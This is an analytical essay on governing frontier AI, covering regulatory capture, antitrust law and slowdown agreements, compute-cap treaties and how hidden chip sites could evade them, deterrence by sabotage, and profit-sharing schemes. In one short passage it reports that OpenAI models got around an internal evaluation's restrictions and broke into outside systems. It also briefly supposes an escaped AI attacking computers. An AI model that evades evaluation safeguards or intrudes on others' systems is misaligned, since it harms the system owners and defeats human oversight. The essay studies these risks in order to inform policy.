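Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, and can watch it decline. Wiener's "uncommons" are extreme risks so rare that nobody has the experience that would prompt action. He adds that public concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims and may even fade when the number is very large. The threat of punishment also fails, because the disaster could destroy the courts that would impose it.

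Governments sometimes act without waiting for a disaster. In the 1990s Congress told NASA to find most of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, although none had struck in recorded history. Astronomers had calculated the danger, and in 1994 had watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. But a telescope survey is cheap, and no company or country falls behind a rival by paying for it. Legislators need much stronger evidence before they slow an industry that many of them regard as vital to national power.

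Near misses could provide that evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Several bills and an exchange of essays between executives followed. But there were no new federal laws by the end of November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Four months is a short time for Congress, so this doesn't prove that legislators cannot learn from warnings. The warnings have also been mild, since no incident that a leading developer has disclosed caused a billion dollars in damage or widespread deaths, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The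 1938 drug law followed a hundred deaths, and it is uncertain whether AI will produce a survivable disaster large enough to change the law.

### Borders and armies

Veitch cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, on the imbalance between large companies and the states that try to control them. The companies move easily across borders, while enforcement is split among many small, poorly funded agencies, each responsible for its own territory and subject. Without cooperation between states, the outcome is similar to that of the fine that applies to only one developer.

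Nemitz's point applies better to tax and data protection than to frontier AI. A company can register in another country fairly easily, but it cannot quickly move a very large data centre, and it needs advanced chips from a handful of suppliers. This gives a few governments unusual power over private developers, though not over one another.

States are especially reluctant to bind their own armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, and Veitch takes this as evidence that even a powerful regulator openly chooses not to regulate some harms. The exclusion is narrower than he implies, because it covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes. A system sold to both banks and armies remains under the Act. A model built only for an army would still be exempt, and that is probably the model a rival state would fear most. Governments also buy AI for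 surveillance and security, as Nemitz observes, which makes them unwilling to reveal how it works.

National law can restrain soldiers, and many countries have made it a crime for their own forces to use chemical weapons. But they did so under a treaty that also binds other countries. A legislature acting alone would be asking its generals to give up a weapon that the enemy may keep.

### Who writes the rules

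Regulatory capture occurs when the companies that a law is meant to control shape it to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep new competitors out. Frontier developers are easy to inspect because there are few of them, but this also makes it easier for them to agree on what to ask for.

Members of the Trump administration made this charge repeatedly in 2026. In September, Vice-President JD Vance called it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared their request to a Trojan horse (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argued that the companies could slow down without the government's permission (Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's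 Bluff*, on the conservative site Townhall). After Amodei's second essay, Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture.

Sacks mainly argues that complying with the rules has fixed costs, which are about the same for a large company as for a small one. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of sales for a developer with sales of $50 billion, and 200 per cent for a start-up with sales of $10 million. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, Sacks also said that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to begin at 10^25 operations of training, although the leading models take about a hundred times as many. He said a start-up that adapted a freely available model of that size would "presumably" inherit all the same duties.

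Anthropic's answer is to exempt smaller companies. Its June framework, on which it based its draft bill, covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts. If the final law keeps the financial condition, most start-ups will be exempt whatever the computing threshold. But safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, Ya Libnan reports. A law that exempts every small company may miss some dangerous models, so legislators cannot remove the risk of capture simply by raising the threshold.

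Amodei's answer to why the companies don't just slow down is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." In September, TechRadar objected that none of the companies had yet named a model it would delay. By the end of November, Amodei said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That is a real sacrifice, but six weeks is too short to tell whether a company would accept a long delay.

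The companies' motives are probably mixed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to letting the industry police itself. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are genuine, but he also thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable. A September Mozilla report put the best freely available models only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones, so a rule that slowed such competitors would be worth a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic.

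The text of a bill is better evidence of capture than anyone's motives. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. A November essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a stricter rule that would let an agency stop training before disaster was imminent, and thezvi reports that he opposes broad federal override of state law. The draft came first, so Anthropic may have changed its position, but legislators who adopted the draft would get a weaker law than Amodei now recommends.

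The usual protection against capture is to have people who don't depend on the industry write and enforce the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart's expert agency would have to encourage competition as well as require safety tests, so it would have a reason to notice when a safety rule served mainly to exclude rivals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has instead proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body would have more technical knowledge, but the companies it supervised could influence it more easily.

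### When rivals agree to slow down

Developers that cannot wait for a law might agree among themselves to slow down, but in the United States the agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement on a common way of testing models. An agreement that nobody would release a stronger model for six months would look much more like a limit on output.

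The companies would say they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that defendants may not argue that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from balancing safety against lost competition.

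On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that they did so mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July statement by AI employees as a sign that the coordination began earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over 'illegal agreement'*.

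The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which is prudent, since the Supreme Court has long protected competitors who lobby the government together. They object only to private agreements among the companies to slow down.

To win, the subscribers must first prove that there was an agreement. Courts can infer one from public statements and matching behaviour. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let a case proceed against twelve makers of containerboard, which is used to make cardboard boxes. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers' Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) explains that this was partly because the companies had announced price rises at nearly the same time and then carried them out. The AI executives also spoke in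 public within hours of one another. But the containerboard makers were accused of seven rounds of price rises, whereas no AI company had announced a particular delay when the subscribers sued.

The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. In a separate case, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available (Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026)). AI subscribers would similarly struggle to prove which model they would otherwise have had, and when.

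The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let it split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

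Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that even a weak lawsuit can deter cooperation. In an assurance game, developers need good evidence that their rivals will be careful, and lawyers may advise them against the conversations that would provide it. Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety discussions. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work, which suggests that companies can do some useful things under existing law. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

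Opponents fear that companies would use the antitrust exemption to protect their profits. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Several of the Chamber of Commerce's experts are less hostile to the companies, but nearly all reject a special exemption. One recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and others expect Congress to write a clumsy law that technology soon makes obsolete.

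Most of these experts prefer guidance. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Such letters could greatly reduce the legal risk of joint testing and sharing incident reports. They would help less with an agreed delay, because a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, and subscribers brought the September suit without any government involvement. Congress could pass a statute protecting the companies from such suits, or it could set the pace itself. Each developer would then be obeying the law and need no agreement with its rivals. Antitrust law therefore mainly obstructs a private substitute for regulation, and it matters most while Congress fails to act.

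### Whether AI escapes the law altogether

Veitch goes further than these objections and argues that the law cannot hold highly autonomous AI responsible at all. He calls this condition "algorithmic a-legality". An illegal act breaks a rule that applies to it, whereas an a-legal act fits neither the legal nor the illegal category. When a company copies books to train a model, a court can decide whether the company broke copyright law. When the trained model later makes its own decisions, Veitch says, no legal person has made them. The model does not fear prison and has no intentions that a court could recognise.

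He thinks authoritarian states are in the same position, since they cannot frighten a program or rely on its loyalty. One of his examples is an AI agent that controls its own money and computing power and runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, so there may be no single operator for a government to arrest.

One reply to the comparison with the horse is that the law holds the horse's owner responsible. States likewise control reactors and viruses, which do not understand punishment either, by regulating the people who build, own and handle them. Veitch shows that punishing an AI system would be futile, but not that a state is unable to stop a company from training one or to order a data centre to switch it off. His claim holds only for a system that nobody can control any longer, and by then the catastrophe that regulation was meant to prevent would already be under way.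 The blockchain agent is a harder case, but somebody has to build and release it, so the law can act before its release. A-legality is therefore an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which control becomes impossible instead of expensive.

Veitch also doubts the law because he thinks modern legal systems protect the property and market competition that drive AI development, so serious control would require changing the foundations of those systems. This argument concerns the economic order, and it would hold even if AI systems could be punished like people.

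Most of the failures in this section also occur outside existential risk. Banking regulators face lobbying and foreign competition, and antitrust law can hinder rivals who want to cooperate on pollution. Oil shippers and chemical companies can cause more harm than they can pay for. States manage these problems imperfectly and improve their rules over decades. They cannot rely on gradual improvement for existential risk, because a single late rule or military exemption could be enough for a disaster from which nobody recovers. Nobody could be held liable after the worst outcome, either. Both differences are reasons to prefer licences and limits that apply before training over compensation afterwards, although these measures would not extend a country's law to foreign governments.

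## The view that only international control can work

A domestic law leaves foreign governments free to race, so some writers conclude that only a limit on every country can prevent the worst disasters. The general argument dates from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

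He uses the atomic bomb to show how much luck was involved. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close its physics departments and confiscate glass, but students would soon work out how to do it. Among millions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and many cities would be lost.

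Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch their citizens closely enough to prevent every serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

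Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. That includes disasters from which humanity could recover, so the hypothesis is broader than a claim about existential risk. He treats it as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Which dangers come from incentives

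Bostrom uses the easily made bomb as an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. A Type-0 vulnerability can lead to disaster through bad luck, without malice. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". He considers this accident extremely unlikely, but experts do miscalculate. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy, and it released 15.

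The other two types come from incentives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have reason to do something devastating. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that fear would have pushed each side to strike first, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear scenario. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. His example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15 or 20 degrees. He suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of their income could tempt half the world's people to do this kind of damage.

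Type 2a is a multipolar trap between a few actors, and Type 2b is an externality spread over millions. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could belong to Type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He illustrates this pressure with another invented history, in which the scientists of the Manhattan Project calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

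Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives.
3. Police individuals so well that nobody can carry out a seriously destructive act.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He rejects a general halt to invention because it would stop humanity from ever developing further, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Governments can still slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this mostly delays the danger. Changing people's motives would do little about easily made weapons, since a single remaining fanatic might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He guesses that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Changing motives is more promising where the danger comes from a handful of governments.

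Preventive policing and national law deal with individuals, so they fail against incentives between states. A government that perfectly controlled everyone inside its borders could still order a first strike. It could also enforce any limit on its own country's emissions, but the climate would still depend on whether enough other governments adopted limits. That leaves global governance. According to Bostrom, it makes the solution to a Type-2a problem "trivial", because the governing body can forbid the destructive use and send inspectors.

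Creating a world authority is hard because states would first have to solve the same cooperation problem that made them need it. Bostrom acknowledges this, and points out that decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. He also warns that once a danger becomes obvious, disaster can come before negotiations are finished. But states may not need a world authority if they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. A treaty with good inspections could then be enough.

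### Why one developer is enough

There is reason to want a common rule even without a race. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take an action that would affect the whole group, and each judges independently whether to take it. The action then happens more often than it should, because it happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it.

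Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 per cent. With twenty developers it would be 64 per cent. If the ten had to decide by majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about three in a million.

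These figures assume that the developers err independently. If they all trusted the same faulty test, they would all make the same mistake. The risk with ten developers could then be as low as 5 per cent, but a vote would not reduce it. Independent evaluators are therefore useful only if they don't all copy one another's methods.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer to the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not support the principle. Inventors and dissidents have often done good by ignoring what most people thought. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but it is a weaker objection for existential risk, because societies survived the mistakes of past mavericks and could correct them.

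### How a treaty on AI would work

AI inspectors would look for chips, much as nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium. People can copy software and ideas at almost no cost, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. Few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

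Several groups have drafted treaties around this control point. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone.

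The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other countries could later join, and a technical body would do the daily work. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. For models that already exist, the limit on further training would be 10^23 operations.

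The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times as much computing as the draft allows. The plan is therefore a halt, which could last for decades, and goes much further than the pacing Amodei proposes. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, and because better methods will make runs of any size more powerful. The technical body could permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

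To enforce the limits, countries would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would stay at the site, watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check it. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

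Inspectors would also track every new AI chip from the factory to its declared site. Export controls would reward countries for joining, since members could buy chips but sellers would normally have to refuse countries outside the agreement. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

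The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China on a large scale since October 2022, but its purpose is to stay ahead. These controls may complicate a treaty by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. Inspectors would find a second supply chain harder to follow than one that runs through a few companies. But the controls also give Washington something to offer in negotiations.

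Each member would have to pass laws to punish companies and researchers who broke the rules. Much of the enforcement would still be conventional regulation, but all members would enforce the same rules. If a country itself broke the agreement, the council could demand closer monitoring, make it give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that other members act to disrupt its project.

The weakest part of the draft is that the council decides by consensus. China or the United States could block a finding against itself, or a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice) on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum.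 If either power found the other cheating, its main peaceful response would be to stop complying as well. That threat is enough to keep both complying if each prefers mutual restraint to a secret lead, as in an assurance game, but a state that preferred the lead might still cheat and hope that its rival noticed too late.

### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was close to dominance. It might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and could end by bombing data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would attempt to dominate. They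 call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

In the two-developer game, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff a developer can expect from racing alone. If that payoff fell from 4 to 2.5, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. The threat would work like a fine imposed by the rival rather than a court. This is the main attraction of the idea, since no court can fine a great power.

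But nuclear deterrence depends on an event everyone can recognise, such as a missile landing. AI improves gradually and partly in secret, so two governments could easily disagree about when a project had become intolerable. A state might attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Sabotage also only delays a developer that has kept copies of its model, and bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to fear both that a rival will win and that it will lose control of its AI. But two states advancing at the same speed might tolerate each other's risks to keep taking their own.

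A treaty could make the threat less dangerous by defining which projects are off limits and giving inspectors a way to detect them. Scher and colleagues also want chips kept in known places, partly because other countries could then disable them more easily if a member kept breaking the agreement. The two approaches therefore overlap, and they differ mostly in whether states agree on the limit before anyone threatens force.

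### What governments have agreed

No government has accepted anything like these limits. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The British prime minister has also called for a global pact on AI, but that call is not binding.

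An incident channel could be useful in a crisis. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But a channel does not limit training or let anyone inspect a data centre. Scher and colleagues propose to reach their agreement in stages, starting with building confidence and sharing information, and the dialogue would fit the earliest stage. Governments with no intention of accepting limits might hold the same talks, so the dialogue is weak evidence that a treaty is coming.

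### Hidden sites and cheaper training

If states cannot check compliance with a treaty, it would restrain only the honest states. The most obvious way to cheat is to hide chips. Scher and colleagues estimate how easily inspectors could find sites of different sizes and how quickly each site could reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would take the same site a hundred times as long.

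| Chips at the site (H100 or equivalent) | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | How easily others could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | With great difficulty |

Large sites are hard to hide because they need substations, power lines and cooling that satellites can see. Ten thousand H100s use about 7 megawatts before cooling. A site with a thousand uses a tenth of that and might look like an ordinary commercial building, yet it could exceed the treaty's limit in under two weeks. But a run of 10^26 operations would take it more than three years, during which an engineer might talk or an intelligence service might notice. Inspections are therefore much better at preventing a secret frontier project than at enforcing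 the exact limit in the draft.

Smuggling makes chips harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 chips would fill ten sites of 10,000 each. Inspectors would have to compare sales records with the chips they found, question technicians and watch the black market. Under the text of the draft, countries would have 120 days to gather all the chips it covers, but locating the smallest groups would take two years by the estimate in an appendix.

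Better training methods are a more serious problem, because they would weaken the treaty even if nobody hid a chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need 10^24 a little over four years from now and 10^22 a little over eight years from now, when anyone could train it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years of improvement at once.

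For this reason the draft would also ban some research, including work on better general training methods, on training across many scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors from the United States and China would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and be stationed inside some organisations. This is feasible for the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading companies, but Scher and colleagues accept that a few people trying a completely different approach on ordinary computers would be hard to detect. In the United States such a ban might also violate freedom of speech. The government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether it had that power.

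Part of the draft is out of date. In August 2025 the draft said that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors needed to watch only for training. Amodei now lists automated AI research among the main dangers. Inspectors would probably also have to check what people use models for, which is harder and reveals more private information.

A treaty can be useful without catching every violation, as long as it slows a secret project enough for others to discover and stop it. Chip inspections could probably do that for several years if they began soon. They are much less convincing as protection for the decades that Scher and colleagues may want, because by then the treaty's success would depend entirely on the ban on research.

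### The danger of a permanent tyranny

An institution that can stop every country and person from building a dangerous technology could also stop them from removing it from power. The economist Bryan Caplan set out this fear in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past tyrannies weakened partly because their subjects and leaders could see that freer countries were richer, and because rival states opposed them. A world government would have no rivals. Caplan feared that new technology might also help rulers detect dissent and avoid succession struggles, and he thought an eternity of such rule could be worse than extinction.

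A permanent global tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so it belongs in the same calculation as extinction. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose a world authority reduced the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 4 and created a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk would fall only from 10 per cent to 9. If the chance of tyranny were 7 per cent, the total would rise to 11.

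Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also describes how full preventive policing could work. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software would analyze the recordings, and officers would step in when something looked suspicious. If the system cost 140 dollars per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

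He answers that engineers could design a surveillance system to require the consent of several independent bodies before each use and to show officials only what they need. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a harsher one built in panic after a disaster, and that some added risk of tyranny could be worth accepting if the alternative were devastation. He does not conclude that the world should build such a system, because he leaves aside the other arguments for and against it.

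The point about panic is the strongest, since frightened governments often take powers they later keep. But it holds only if the careful system keeps its safeguards. The government that installs a safeguard can usually remove it, and bodies meant to be independent are least so when a single authority appoints them all. Bostrom also allows that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary control on everyone else. That might stabilise the world, but it is close to what Caplan feared.

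Controlling AI doesn't yet require anything so extreme. The tags are a response to weapons that anyone can make at home, whereas frontier training happens in a few enormous buildings. Under the MIRI draft, most people would never meet an inspector. The United States and China would each hold a veto, so neither could easily use the agreement against the other. They could still use it together against everyone else, since they would jointly decide which countries received chipmaking machines and which research was legal.

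Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is fair if such a system would obey anyone, which they doubt. It also supports a narrow agreement better than a broad one, because an institution that counts chips has much less power over ordinary life than one that tracks researchers. The draft agreement provides for both.

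The cheaper training becomes, the more an agreement has to cover. Scher and colleagues admit that if methods keep improving, home computers could eventually train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. AI would then resemble Bostrom's easily made bomb, and governments would have to choose between mass surveillance and accepting the risk.

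## The view that the rewards and the technology should be changed

A treaty has to last as long as the forbidden technology stays tempting, and cheaper training makes cheating easier every year. Some writers would rather leave development legal and change what a winner gains from it, or change which technologies people build first. In the two-developer game, a developer who races while the other takes care gets 4, and the careful one gets 1. Each gets 3 if both take care and 2 if both race. These writers want to change those numbers.

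### Sharing the prize

Suppose the developers agree in advance that one who wins by racing alone will pay the other 1.5. Both then end with 2.5. Each developer now does better by being careful, whatever its rival does (3 against 2.5 if the rival is careful, 2.5 against 2 if it races). Any payment above 1 has this effect, provided the winner actually pays.

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that companies promise to give away part of any profit so large that only a fundamental advance in AI could produce it. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world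 output is $268 trillion. It owes 1 per cent of $2.41 trillion and 20 per cent of $2.32 trillion, which comes to $488 billion, and keeps about nine-tenths of its profit.

A company might agree to this because an early promise is cheap. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at about $650 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They also think American law would allow the promise, because courts judge a company's spending by what it could expect at the time. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later earned him more than $5.3 billion. But it may now be too late to make the promise cheaply. On the same assumptions, a company with a 50 per cent chance of such profits would be giving up about $32 billion.

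The clause would do little to slow a race. The money goes to humanity at large, so the losing developer's payoff of 1 barely changes. Taking a tenth from the lone racer's payoff of 4 leaves 3.6, which is still more than 3, and a careful winner would have to pay too. This is partly deliberate, because O'Keefe and colleagues want companies that sign to always gain by earning more and to remain competitive with those that don't. Their main aims were to help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality, keep societies stable and strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. A clause severe enough to change a developer's choice would attract fewer signatories.

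### One project instead of several

Governments could also end the race by combining the developers into one project. Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva, which belongs to a group of states that share its costs and results. If every serious developer joined the project and stopped its private work, nobody could race alone, so the payoffs of 4 and 1 would disappear. The members would choose together between 3 each and 2 each.

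Most plans for a "CERN for AI" have a different aim. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a European version in 2024. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argued that such a project could give Europe the computing power to build its own frontier models, when Europe lagged behind the United States and China. The think tank's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), puts more weight on trustworthy systems. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends a partnership of "bridge powers", so that they do not become dependent in a world with two AI powers, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents.

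Airbus is the closer precedent, because European governments backed it to compete with American aircraft makers. A public laboratory of this kind would add a developer to the race and leave the others' payoffs largely unchanged. It could still do safety research that no company would pay for. It would also have no shareholders demanding an early release, although the governments funding it might be just as impatient.

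A single project that replaced all the others would hold enormous power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses a proposed "multinational AGI consortium" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and expects that, if it succeeded, it would naturally turn into a minimal world government. In nine small online polls, he asked people whether they would rather let one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. Most respondents chose delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven. His respondents are not a cross-section of the public, and many probably distrust central power, but the polls are some evidence that a merger could be less popular than a slowdown.

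### Taxing compute

A tax on compute would charge developers for the computing they use, or add to the price of each chip. Like the fine, it would reduce both of a racer's possible payoffs, 4 and 2. Careful developers train models too, so only the extra tax that a racer pays affects the choice of whether to race. An agency could collect the tax without proving that anyone had acted dangerously, and the tax would be hard to evade because a few companies sell nearly all the chips.

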